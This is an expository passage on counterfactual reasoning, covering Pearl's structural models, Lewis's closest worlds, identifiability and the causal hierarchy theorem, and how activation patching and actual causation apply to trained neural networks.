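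The improvement suggests that evidence about the individual case is useful, but the two methods also differed in other ways. In addition, a sibling only approximates the same baby at a different weight.

Questions that compare more than two situations, such as what would have happened under each of three treatments, require one copy of the endogenous variables per situation, with all copies sharing a single set of exogenous variables. The twin construction has also become a standard way to define counterfactuals mathematically. *A Mathematical Introduction to Causality* (Forré and Mooij, 2025) begins its chapter on counterfactuals with it.

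### Lewis's closest worlds

Before Pearl, the philosopher David Lewis proposed that "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if, among the possible worlds where A happens, C happens in those most similar to ours. Such a world may need a small "miracle", a local exception to our world's laws, for A to happen.

The difficulty is defining similarity. In 1975, the philosopher Kit Fine considered the sentence "Had Nixon pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started." Most people would accept it. But a world in which Nixon presses the button and a disconnected switch prevents the war is much more like ours than a world in which the war happens. If similarity means overall resemblance, the sentence is false.

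In Pearl's account, we replace the mechanism that determines whether Nixon presses the button and leave the wiring intact, so the war starts. Pearl describes the do operation as a principled replacement for Lewis's miracles, since it is the smallest change to the model that makes the antecedent true.

In 1979 Lewis answered Fine by ranking possible worlds first by how well they avoid large violations of the laws of nature, and then by how long they match the actual world exactly. Approximate resemblance after the event counts for little or nothing. On this ranking, the war starts if Nixon presses the button. Disconnecting the switch would take a second miracle and still would not restore an exact match, because Nixon would remember pressing the button.

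The two accounts can therefore agree in many cases. Pearl shows that his procedure is equivalent to a version of "imaging", which moves each possible world's probability to the most similar worlds where the antecedent holds. The equivalence requires treating worlds with the same history as equally similar and giving them probability in proportion to what they had before.

Pearl's account is easier to calculate with because its equations replace a separate judgement of similarity for each question. It still depends on judgement, since two people who disagree about which variables to include, or which ones affect which, will write different models and may reach different answers.

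The structural account also covers fewer sentences than Lewis's theory, which gives a truth value to any counterfactual, including "if X had been 2 or 3". Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, acknowledges that the original account excludes such sentences and uses imaging to extend it to them. In the running example, Y would have been 9 if X had been 2 and 12 if X had been 3, but the equations alone don't determine which applies.

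## When data and assumptions fix a counterfactual

In the medical example, the answer of 0.71 for an untreated patient who did not recover depended on assuming that treatment never prevents a recovery. Without this assumption, many models fit the same recovery rates but give different answers.

A counterfactual is identifiable if it has the same value in every model that fits the data and the stated assumptions. A new experiment or a further assumption can therefore make it identifiable. To prove that a counterfactual is not identifiable, we only need two models that both fit but give it different values.

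### A range of answers from a perfect trial

Suppose a very large randomised trial finds that 80% of patients recover with treatment and 30% recover without it. Let h be the share of patients whom treatment harms, meaning that they recover only if untreated.

Everyone who recovers untreated either always recovers or belongs to the harmed group, so the share who always recover is 0.3 − h. Everyone who recovers with treatment either always recovers or belongs to the helped group, so the helped share is 0.8 − (0.3 − h), or 0.5 + h. The remaining 0.2 − h never recover. No share can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 0.2.

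As before, an untreated patient who did not recover belongs either to the helped group or to the group that never recovers, and these add up to 0.7 whatever h is. Writing X = 1 for treatment and Y = 1 for recovery, we get

$$P(Y_{1} = 1 \mid X = 0, Y = 0) = \frac{0.5 + h}{0.7}.$$

| Harmed (h) | Never recover | Helped | Always recover | Untreated, did not recover: chance of recovery if treated | Treated, did not recover: chance of recovery if untreated |
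|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

Every row predicts the same trial results, so a larger trial would not narrow the range from 0.71 to 1. For a treated patient who did not recover, the trial leaves the answer completely open. Vlontzos and colleagues explain the problem by counting unknowns and constraints. The four shares add up to 1, which leaves three unknowns, but the two recovery rates supply only two constraints.

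The monotonicity assumption, that treatment harms nobody, sets h to 0 and selects the first row. Epidemiologists often make a similar assumption about risk factors, that exposure never protects anyone from the disease. Vlontzos and colleagues describe two models in which 2/3 of exposed people and 1/3 of unexposed people become ill. In the first model, half of the unexposed people who became ill would have stayed healthy if exposed, while in the second, none would have. An epidemiologist would probably reject the first model because exposure protects some people in it.

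A trial can refute monotonicity if some group of patients recovers less often with treatment. It usually can't confirm monotonicity, because every group might contain a few harmed patients and a larger number of helped ones. An exception is when nobody recovers without treatment, in which case h must be 0 and the trial alone determines the counterfactual.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such exceptions are rare in a precise sense. Their theorem covers acyclic models with finitely many endogenous variables, each with finitely many values. In the theorem, a model's counterfactual level "collapses" to its interventional level if every SCM with the same endogenous variables and all the same interventional probabilities also has all the same counterfactual probabilities. Collapse between other levels is defined the same way.

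Models that agree on every counterfactual form a class, and each class can be encoded as a point. The causal hierarchy theorem is that the set of points at which any level collapses to a lower one has Lebesgue measure zero.

Lebesgue measure generalises length, area and volume to any number of dimensions. Each point here is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the points with a collapse take up no volume, just as a line takes up no area in a square. If someone drew a model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of a collapse would be 0. In the claim that the levels almost always remain distinct, "almost always" refers to this probability, not to how often scientists come across models with a collapse.

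Some models do collapse, meaning that experimental results determine every counterfactual. In one example from Bareinboim and colleagues, X is a coin toss and Y copies it exactly. Any model that matches the experiments must also make Y copy X in every case. The trial in which nobody recovers without treatment is another example. Models with exact rules like these have measure zero among all possible models, but people build machines that follow such rules.

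The proof for interventions and counterfactuals swaps outcomes between cases. If one patient never recovers and another always does, with or without treatment, swapping their outcomes under treatment means that treatment now helps the first and harms the second. This changes the counterfactuals but leaves the trial's recovery rates the same. Bareinboim and colleagues show that such a swap, made with a small probability, is possible in any model with some non-trivial probabilistic relationship between its variables.

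The theorem has no exceptions between association and intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also concludes that interventional facts never follow from associations without assumptions. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the theorem to a coarse model of a more detailed system. A coarse model that matches the system on every intervention is almost never guaranteed to match it on every counterfactual.

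A failure to collapse means that at least one question remains open, but others may have definite answers. In our trial, for example, the helped share minus the harmed share is 0.5 for every value of h. The theorem assumes no knowledge of the graph or the form of the mechanisms, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result.

Some unusual experiments can also go beyond the interventional level. Park and Lee study systems where an experimenter can, in a single case, give different mechanisms different versions of the same input. In the running model, this would mean computing Z as if X were 2 and Y as if X were 1. But they point out that a counterfactual can be defined mathematically even when no available experiment can measure it.

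*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* notes that researchers sometimes defend an assumption by arguing that it excludes only a negligible part of all possible models. That argument doesn't work for monotonicity, which requires h to be exactly 0 and so excludes almost every model in the theorem's sense. A treatment may harm nobody, but the evidence for that has to come from knowledge of how the treatment works.

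### Mechanisms that give one answer

When an outcome is continuous, we can often get a unique counterfactual by restricting how the exogenous variable enters the mechanism. Let Y = f(X, U), with U independent of X and no hidden common causes. If only one value of U could have produced the observed Y from the observed X, abduction returns that value.

Three common families of mechanism have this property. In the examples below, X was 1, and abduction gives U = 2 each time.

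| Mechanism | How to recover U | Example | Observed Y | Y if X had been 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive noise: Y = g(X) + U | Subtract g(X) from Y | Y = X² + U | 3 | 6 |
| Location-scale: Y = l(X) + s(X)U, with s(X) > 0 | Subtract l(X), then divide by s(X) | Y = X + (1 + X)U | 5 | 8 |
| Post-nonlinear: Y = k(g(X) + U), with k invertible | Undo k, then subtract g(X) | Y = (X + U)³ | 27 | 64 |

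*Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what goes wrong when two exogenous values fit the same observation. A simple case is Y = U² + XU. If X = 0 and Y = 4, U could be 2 or −2. Had X been 1, Y would have been 6 if U = 2, or 2 if U = −2.

Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023) group the three families as bijective generation mechanisms in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*. For each value of X, such a mechanism maps the values of U one-to-one onto the values of Y. Abduction within any one model therefore gives a single value of U, but different models that fit the data might give values that lead to different counterfactuals.

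The models must agree if U is independent of X and Y is strictly monotone in U, always rising with U or always falling with it, in the same direction for every X. We can see why by comparing ranks. Suppose a student did one hour of homework and scored higher than 90% of the students who did one hour. If scores rise with U, her U is higher than 90% of theirs. Because U is independent of homework, her U also exceeds that of 90% of the students who did two hours. Had she done two hours, she would therefore have got the score that beats 90% of that group. In symbols, if F(x, y) is the share of cases with X = x whose outcome is at most y, then

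$$y' = F^{-1}\big(x',\, F(x, y)\big).$$

Everything on the right-hand side comes from the data, so we can compute the counterfactual without learning the student's U in its original units. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that two bijective mechanisms give the same counterfactuals if and only if a relabelling of U that is the same for every X turns one mechanism into the other.

This kind of monotonicity concerns the effect of U on the outcome, whereas the assumption in the trial concerned the effect of treatment, but the two are closely related. Suppose we could rank all patients by a single number U, with a higher U never making recovery less likely. The top 30% would recover untreated and the top 80% would recover with treatment, so treatment would harm nobody. If a patient did not recover untreated, abduction would place their U in the bottom 70%, which is a range instead of a point.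 Patients in the top 50 of those 70 percentage points would recover with treatment, so the probability that this patient would have recovered if treated is again 50/70, or about 0.71.

The assumption requires that an intervention never change how people rank on the outcome. If one patient has higher blood pressure than another when neither takes a drug, she must still have higher blood pressure when both take it. That seems doubtful for a drug that works well in some people and hardly at all in others.

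The monotonicity assumption is more plausible in video streaming, which Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues used as a test case. The download speed for a piece of video depends on the chosen quality and on the capacity of the slowest network link, which is the unobserved U. At any given quality, more capacity means a faster download. The researchers used a simulator that could supply the true counterfactuals. When they trained their method on randomly chosen qualities, its mean squared error was about 4% of the error of a standard simulation, which assumes that quality does not affect speed. The simulator satisfied the monotonicity assumption, so the test favoured their method.

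In ordinary use, streaming software chooses the quality in response to network conditions, so U and X are no longer independent. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that the counterfactual can still be identified using an instrument, a variable that is independent of U and affects the outcome only through X. The instrument must take at least as many values as X and influence X strongly. They used the random assignment of different streaming algorithms as their instrument, and their error was 10% of the standard simulation's.

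One-to-one mechanisms and independence are not enough to fix a counterfactual when the outcome is made of many numbers, such as an image, as De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025) explain in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*.

### Why a good fit is not enough

Researchers often train a generative model to reproduce the distribution of Y for each X, then treat the model as the mechanism and use it for abduction, action and prediction. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) shows how this can fail even when the graph is known and there are no hidden common causes.

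In their example, X is 0 or 1 and U is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. When X = 1, Y = U. When X = 0, there are two candidate mechanisms:

$$\text{shifted: } Y = U - 1, \qquad \text{mirrored: } Y = -U.$$

The shifted and mirrored mechanisms both spread Y evenly between −1 and 0, so they produce identical data. Suppose we observe X = 0 and Y = −0.2. Under the shifted mechanism, U is 0.8, so Y would have been 0.8 had X been 1. Under the mirrored mechanism, U is 0.2, so Y would have been 0.2.

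A model trained on this data could learn either mechanism. Both would get the same score on any amount of new data, because the score depends only on the distribution of Y for each X. Requiring Y to rise with U for both values of X excludes the mirrored mechanism. But if the mirrored mechanism were the true one, a model with this restriction would still fit the data perfectly and give the wrong counterfactual.

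The same problem can go unnoticed when several trained models agree. If their architecture forces Y to increase with U, they will all preserve ranks, so their agreement is not evidence about whether ranks are preserved in the world.

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues measured how large the errors can be in a task where a model had to predict the rest of an ellipse from one point. Each record gave an angle and the point on the ellipse at that angle, but the lengths of the ellipse's two axes were hidden. A third recorded variable influenced both the lengths and the angle. The method that used this causal structure had an average error of 1%, while two generative models trained without it had average errors above 6,500%.

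De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues argue that counterfactuals from deep generative models can't justifiably be interpreted as causal without a proof of identifiability. This standard is strict, and an approximate answer may sometimes be good enough, so Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman propose estimating the worst-case error of a trained model's counterfactuals. In their tests, the estimated error was negligible for a model known to be identifiable.

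### Neural causal models

*Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (Xia, Pan and Bareinboim, 2023) gives a general test of whether data and assumptions fix a counterfactual, by searching for models that fit both but give it different values. A neural causal model is an SCM whose mechanisms are feed-forward networks and whose exogenous variables are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The researcher supplies the graph, including any hidden common causes, and variables with a hidden common cause share an exogenous variable.

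This choice of mechanisms loses no generality. Xia and colleagues prove that, for any SCM whose endogenous variables have finitely many values, some neural causal model with the same graph matches it at all three levels.

The test trains two copies of the model. Both must reproduce the available records and experiments, but one is trained to make the counterfactual probability as low as possible and the other to make it as high as possible. If both copies give the same value, the counterfactual is identifiable and that value is the answer. Otherwise, the procedure reports failure. In our trial, one copy would move towards 0.71 and the other towards 1. A researcher who knows that treatment harms nobody would have to build this restriction into the networks, because the graph does not express it.

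The graph can still rule out models that no experiment could. Xia and colleagues imagine a casino that has three slot machines and uses each customer's mood to predict which one they will choose. The casino sets the chance of winning at 0.4 on that machine and at 0.2 and 0.6 on the other two. Averaged over customers, every machine pays out 0.4 of the time, whether customers choose freely or an experimenter assigns them. But customers who chose machine 2 would have won 0.6 of the time on machine 0. A graph with no hidden common cause of choice and winning excludes this model, because it implies that a customer's choice is independent of whether they would have won on another machine.

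With unlimited data and perfect training, the test is always correct. Xia and colleagues also tried it under ordinary conditions, in 32 combinations of graph, question and available data, mostly with binary variables. They compared two ways of training. One used a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce samples that a second network cannot tell apart from real data. The other maximised the probability of the data directly. The adversarial version was more accurate on average, and with enough samples its estimates of identifiable quantities had errors below 0.05. The direct version did slightly better when the answer was identifiable but much worse when it was not, apparently because it tended to classify everything as identifiable. Poor optimisation can cause this mistake, because if training stops before the two copies reach their extremes, the measured gap between them is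 too small.

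## A trained network as a structural causal model

The neural causal models of Xia and colleagues use networks in place of unknown mechanisms. When the system we want to understand is itself a trained network, we already have its mechanisms, which are the formulas in the program with the trained weights filled in.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats a network's computation graph, which shows the numbers that go into each calculation, as its causal graph. This graph describes the network's own workings. The paper does not claim that networks learn causal models of their training data or reason about causes.

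A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output is enough to show the match:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0,\, x_2), \quad y = 2h_1 + h_2 - h_3.$$

| Part of the SCM | In a trained network | In the small network |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous variables, U | The input, and any random numbers the program draws | x₁ and x₂ |
| Endogenous variables, V | The activations and the output | h₁, h₂, h₃ and y |
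| Mechanisms, F | The formulas with their trained weights | The four equations |
| Distribution, P(U) | The collection of inputs under study | Whatever inputs we choose |
| Causal graph | The computation graph | x₁ → h₁, x₂ → h₁, x₁ → h₂, x₂ → h₃, and an arrow from each hidden unit to y |

On the input (3, 1), the activations are h₁ = 2, h₂ = 3 and h₃ = 1, so the output is 4 + 3 − 1 = 6.

The program contains everything in the table except the distribution, which researchers supply by choosing inputs. Their choice can change an average over runs, but not a counterfactual about one recorded run.

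### Checking the six assumptions

If we hold the input fixed and change only activations, a network meets four of the six assumptions behind structural causal models fairly easily. A fifth, that the exogenous variables are independent, often fails, but we don't need it. We can read the graph from the program, and a feed-forward network has no cycles. A language model feeds each word it produces back in as input, but this creates no cycle because each pass through the network happens at a separate time. In the transformer, the usual design for language models, activations at one position in the text also cannot depend on later positions.

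Modularity holds for activations. If we overwrite h₁, the formulas for h₂, h₃ and y stay the same. In this respect, overwriting an activation resembles fitting Pearl's regulator. Modularity can fail for weights, because many networks use the same weights in several places. For example, an image network may apply one small filter to every patch of a picture, so editing that filter changes many mechanisms at once, as reshaping the chamber does in Cartwright's carburettor.

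The exogenous variables are often not independent. In photographs, for example, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Units also share causes, since x₁ affects both h₁ and h₂. Both would be a problem if the input were hidden, but we know its value.

The exogenous variables determine every other variable, as long as they include any random numbers the network uses. For networks that use randomness, such as image diffusion models, McGrath and colleagues suggest adding an exogenous variable for each source of noise. On some hardware, rounding also varies slightly between runs, though usually too little to matter.

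The remaining assumption, that the variables are the right ones, is harder to judge. We can set each unit separately, so units pass the formal test that colour and shade failed. But McGrath and colleagues point out that most numbers inside a network have no obvious meaning, and that researchers do not know how best to divide a network for analysis. They worked with whole layers, which they thought were probably too coarse.

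The graph of an ordinary network also has no arrows between its inputs, even when the things those inputs describe affect one another. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that predicts income from a person's socioeconomic status, education and job role. A person's socioeconomic status affects their education and job role, but changing the status input leaves the other two inputs unchanged, so rerunning the network shows only the direct effect of status on the prediction.

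Reddy and colleagues add connections between the inputs and train them to compute education from status, and job role from both. An input can then also affect the output indirectly, through other inputs. But the researchers use their knowledge of the world to decide where to put these connections, so the results depend on how accurate that knowledge is.

### Two overrides in the small network

Once we have recorded the run on (3, 1), we can ask what the output would have been if h₁ had been 0, or if it had been 4, its value on the input (5, 1).

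| Step | h₁ set to 0 | h₁ patched from the input (5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Abduction | Keep the recorded input (3, 1) | Keep the recorded input (3, 1) |
| Action | Replace the formula for h₁ by h₁ = 0 | Replace the formula for h₁ by h₁ = 4 |
| Prediction | h₂ = 3, h₃ = 1, so y = 0 + 3 − 1 = 2 | h₂ = 3, h₃ = 1, so y = 8 + 3 − 1 = 10 |

Ablation means setting an activation to zero or some other uninformative value. The right-hand column shows activation patching, in which the replacement value comes from another run. Here, the run on (5, 1) supplies only that value. If we had run the unaltered network on (5, 1), h₂ would have been 5 and the output would have been 12. The patched run gives 10 because h₂ keeps its value from (3, 1). No input to the unaltered network produces this combination of activations.

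Researchers often report a patch's effect as a share of the difference between the outputs of the two ordinary runs. Here those outputs are 6 and 12. Patching h₁ moves the output from 6 to 10, which is two thirds of the difference. Patching h₂ moves it from 6 to 8, which is one third. Patching h₃ changes nothing, because h₃ is 1 in both runs.

The same procedure works on language models. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes a test of how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. A researcher runs the model on "The managers" and saves one component's activation. The researcher then runs the model on "The manager", inserts the saved activation, and measures how far the model's preference shifts from "is" towards "are".

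Abduction is trivial in these examples only because we kept the input. Suppose we had kept only the output, 6. The input (1, −1.5) also gives 6, with h₁ = 2.5, h₂ = 1 and h₃ = 0, but setting h₁ to 0 would then give 1 instead of 2. We would need a probability for each possible input, just as we needed the population shares to reason about a patient's response type.

### Is activation patching counterfactual?

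Joshi and colleagues object that the structural model is missing, and give the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what the model would have produced if its layer 5 activations had been those from "The Colosseum is in". In their view, patching performs only the action step, not abduction or prediction.

Other researchers imply the opposite. McGrath and colleagues write that we know a network's causal model "with complete certainty". *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats a network as a deterministic SCM whose only exogenous variable is the input. On this account, rerunning the network on the same input with one activation replaced completes all three of Pearl's steps.

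For a claim about one run of a deterministic network, the second view is right, because the prompt and the weights determine every activation and the output. Joshi and colleagues ask what else about the model's internal state, beyond the recorded activations, led from the prompt to "Paris", but there is nothing else to find. Abduction means keeping the prompt, and running the program is the prediction step.

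The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the same rerun can be used to answer a counterfactual question about one prompt or to contribute to an average over many. In the coding rules for their pilot study, Joshi and colleagues classify activation patching as interventional, but as counterfactual when the question is about one particular prompt. They leave open when the two levels coincide in transformers.

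Randomness makes their objection more serious. Language models usually assign a probability to each possible next word, and the program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose it draws a number r between 0 and 1, and outputs "Paris" if r is below the probability of "Paris" and "Rome" otherwise. In the recorded run, the probability of "Paris" was 0.6 and r was 0.55, so the output was "Paris". If a patch lowers the probability to 0.5, the same r gives "Rome". Drawing a new r would give "Paris" half the time, which shows how the patched model tends to answer the prompt but not what it would have output in that run.

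Even if we recorded r, the probabilities alone would not determine the counterfactual output. A different program could output "Rome" if r is below the probability of "Rome", and "Paris" otherwise. With r = 0.55, it would output "Paris" both before and after the patch. The two programs have the same probabilities but different counterfactuals, as in the drug trial, but here we can read the code to see which one was running.

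Joshi and colleagues have a stronger case on wider claims. Suppose the patch replaces all of layer 5, at every position in the text. Later layers receive information about the prompt only through layer 5, so if the model outputs "Rome" for the Colosseum prompt, the patched run must also output "Rome". The counterfactual is correct, but it doesn't show that layer 5 represents locations. Likewise, patching all three hidden units of the small network with their values from (5, 1) gives 12, whatever the units do individually.

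Claims about the small network can be sorted by the evidence they need:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| On the input (3, 1), y would have been 2 had h₁ been 0 | One rerun |
| Setting h₁ to 0 lowers y by 4 on average | Reruns on a stated collection of inputs |
| The difference between x₁ and x₂ affects y only through h₁ | Tests of the other routes |
| h₁ represents how far x₁ exceeds x₂ | A definition of "represents", and tests of it across inputs and interventions |

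The third claim is false. For positive inputs, h₂ − h₃ also equals x₁ − x₂, which is why the output was still 2 after we set h₁ to 0. Someone who looked only at the large effect of h₁ could easily have called it the only mechanism.

The pilot study by Joshi and colleagues is mostly evidence about these wider claims. They found that 53.5% of claims could suggest more than the method had shown, usually by a single level. They counted words such as "encodes" as counterfactual claims, although some researchers use them more loosely. Excluding gaps that rested only on conventional wording lowered the figure to 47%.

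The ratings are also uncertain. When seven language models reclassified the same claims, their agreement on how strong the wording was measured 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Joshi and colleagues caution that the study does not show the underlying findings to be unreliable. The study also does not show that a rerun of one recorded input is not a counterfactual.

Claims that a network represents a concept can be wrong even when the evidence looks strong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment in which probes on BERT's activations predicted whether film reviews were positive, doing better than guessing at every layer. The researchers then repeated the analysis on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. The results from the trained network were not statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies at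 any layer.

### Redundant causes

A correct answer about one override can still mislead about what caused the output. Mueller illustrates this with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so testing one throw at a time would suggest that neither mattered.

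Philosophers call this overdetermination. A network with two identical hidden units can have the same structure:

$$a = \max(0, x), \qquad b = \max(0, x), \qquad y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - a - b).$$

On the input x = 1, both units have an activation of 1, and so does the output.

| Override | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

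A researcher who ablates units one at a time would find no effect and might discard both units. Mueller recommends also activating units that are normally inactive. When x = 0, the output is 0, and setting a to 1 raises the output to 1. This shows that a is enough to produce the output, which the ablations did not show.

Another remedy is to override units in groups, but the number of groups grows quickly. The language model GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads. Testing all 10,296 pairs is manageable, but there are about 2 × 10⁴³ groups of all sizes. Mueller suggests searching by building up a group one component at a time, but this can miss units that matter only in combination.

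Engineers can often remove many of a network's weights with little loss of performance, so networks contain a lot of redundancy. Exact overdetermination may be less common. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model. Components usually add to one another's effects, so removing one makes at least a small difference.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that overdetermination is the main reason causal methods can produce several incompatible explanations of the same network. In the example above, a circuit containing only unit a and a circuit containing only unit b both reproduce the output on x = 1. The circuits are equally small, so we cannot choose between them by preferring the simpler explanation or by repeating the same ablation. A different test, such as ablating both units, would at least show that the units are interchangeable.

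### Dependence that does not carry through

If B depends on A and C depends on B, C may still not depend on A. In Mueller's well-known example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

We can write this as a small network, with a for the boulder, b for ducking and y for survival:

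$$b = \max(0, a), \qquad y = 1 - \max(0,\; a - b).$$

When a = 1, b and y are also 1. Setting b to 0 changes y to 0, but setting a to 0 changes b to 0 and leaves y at 1. The boulder endangers the hiker but also prompts the hiker to duck, and these two effects cancel.

Mueller cites two conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that are together sufficient for dependence to be transitive: A can bring about every possible value of B, and every route from A to C passes through B. The boulder example fails the second condition, and Mueller expects most pairs of units in a network to fail it too, because so many routes connect the layers. A whole layer can act as a bottleneck, but a layer is usually too large to interpret as one thing.

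A circuit is a diagram of the components behind a behaviour. If researchers include only components that change the final output, they may leave out the steps that produce an important intermediate result. Mueller found such a gap in a published circuit for how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. The circuit includes a feature (a pattern of activation) in layer 3 that promotes the next item, but it doesn't show how the model computes that feature.

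Mueller repeated the analysis using the feature's own activation as the outcome instead of the model's output, and found earlier features that influenced it. Some in the first layer responded to particular numbers, some in the next layer to lists of numbers, and some in the layer after that to increasing sequences. But including every such local influence would soon make the diagram too large to read.

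### Layers that compensate

In some networks, later components make up for the loss of earlier ones. McGrath and colleagues found this in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, and measured how much each remaining layer contributed to the score of the model's original answer.

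In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more than usual. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect. Some late layers that normally lowered the leading answer's score also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

An earlier study had found backup heads in GPT-2 Small and suggested that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, caused them. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because their model was trained without dropout. They could only speculate about the real cause.

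A network with one main unit and one backup unit shows why this matters for measurement:

$$a = \max(0, x), \qquad b = 0.7 \times \max(0,\; x - a), \qquad y = a + b.$$

On the input x = 1, a is 1, b is 0 and y is 1. If we set a to 0, b rises to 0.7, so y falls by only 0.3, which is the total effect of the override. If we also hold b at its original value of 0, y falls by 1, which is the direct effect.

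Both counterfactuals are correct, but they answer different questions. The total effect measures what would have happened if a had failed, which an engineer deciding whether to remove a would want to know. The direct effect measures how much of the original output came from a. Joshi and colleagues insist that a counterfactual claim should specify what stays fixed, and here that choice changes the answer from 0.3 to 1.

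McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be larger than the layer's direct effect, because removing a layer might also damage later layers that rely on it. For most layers and prompts, they found that the total effect was smaller. An important component can therefore rank low by total effect if other components compensate when it is ablated.

### Actual causes

Halpern and Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" to handle cases like these. It asks which events in one particular case caused the outcome, and it allows us to hold some other variables at their actual values during the test. In the version that Halpern published in 2015, a set of variables with its actual values is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

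1. The variables really had those values, and the outcome really occurred.
2. There is some way to change the variables in the set, while holding some other variables (possibly none) at their actual values, so that the outcome no longer occurs.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

In the network with a backup unit, the outcome of interest is that y is above 0.5. Setting a to 0 leaves y at 0.7, so in a simple test the outcome does not depend on a. But if we also hold b at its actual value of 0, y drops to 0, so a is a cause of the outcome.

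In the network with two identical units, a alone is not a cause of y being 1, because y remains 1 when we set a to 0, whether or not we hold b fixed. The pair of a and b is a cause, because setting both to 0 changes y and setting only one to 0 does not. For the hiker, ducking is a cause of survival and the boulder is not, because if we remove the boulder, the hiker survives whether or not we hold the ducking fixed.

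These verdicts match most people's intuitions, but they depend on how we describe the outcome. If we described the outcome in the backup network as y being above 0.8, setting a to 0 would prevent it without our having to hold b fixed. The definition also gives only a yes-or-no answer, while researchers often want to know how much each component contributed.

McGrath and colleagues suggested that actual causality might help divide responsibility between a component and its backups. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) has since presented an algorithm that finds every actual cause of a network's prediction among the network's inputs, rather than its hidden units. The algorithm requires an SCM that describes how the inputs affect one another.

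Their main example is a network that scores loan applicants and classifies anyone at 0.5 or above as high risk. One applicant, who scores 0.66, has a high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, but no guarantor and no "unsecured exposure". Changing her expenses from high to low lowers her score to 0.41, so her high expenses are a cause of the classification.

Negative cashflow is also a cause, but removing it alone would leave this applicant classified as high risk. In her SCM, the removal would switch unsecured exposure from "no" to "yes". If we remove the negative cashflow and hold unsecured exposure at "no", the classification changes. The change in exposure masks the effect of cashflow, much as a backup unit masks the effect of the unit it replaces.

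A brute-force search for all causes tries each set of variables as the cause, together with each choice of other variables to hold fixed. Strobel and colleagues' algorithm tests many of these choices at once by calculating a range that must contain the network's output for every choice in a group. If every value in the range leaves the classification unchanged, the algorithm discards the group. If every value changes it, the algorithm has found a cause. Otherwise, it splits the group in two and tests each half.

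On artificial test cases, the algorithm finished within three minutes for every SCM of up to 28 variables, while brute force began to time out at 22 variables. About 69% of the completed cases had more than one minimal cause, so an explanation that gives only one will often be incomplete. Strobel and colleagues also studied a network that flags US food-assistance cases for review. When they ignored the relationships between the inputs, the median number of causes rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious according to their SCM.

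The method is far from being able to handle the inside of a language model. It works with yes-or-no variables, whereas activations are continuous. Each variable can be part of the cause, held fixed or left free, which gives about 2 × 10¹³ combinations for 28 variables. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small would give about 5 × 10⁶⁸, even if each head could only be on or off.

### Averages over inputs and interventions

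Researchers usually want to know what a component does across many inputs, so they average the results of many reruns. Asiaee writes the average as

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D,\; I \sim \Pi}\,[\,S(X, I)\,],$$

where X is an input drawn from a distribution D, I is an intervention drawn from a distribution Π, and S is the score for that input and intervention. The value of θ depends on both distributions, and the network determines neither of them.

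We can see this by overriding h₁ in the original small network on three inputs. One override sets h₁ to 0, and the other sets it to 2, its mean over the three inputs.

| Input | h₁ | y | y with h₁ = 0 | y with h₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| (5, 1) | 4 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Average change in y | | | −4 | 0 |

Setting h₁ to 0 lowers the output by 4 on average. Without the third input, the average drop would be 6. Replacing h₁ with its mean has no average effect, because it lowers the output by 4 on (5, 1) and raises it by 4 on (1, 3). It could therefore be accurate to report either that h₁ has no average effect or that it has a large one, depending on the intervention.

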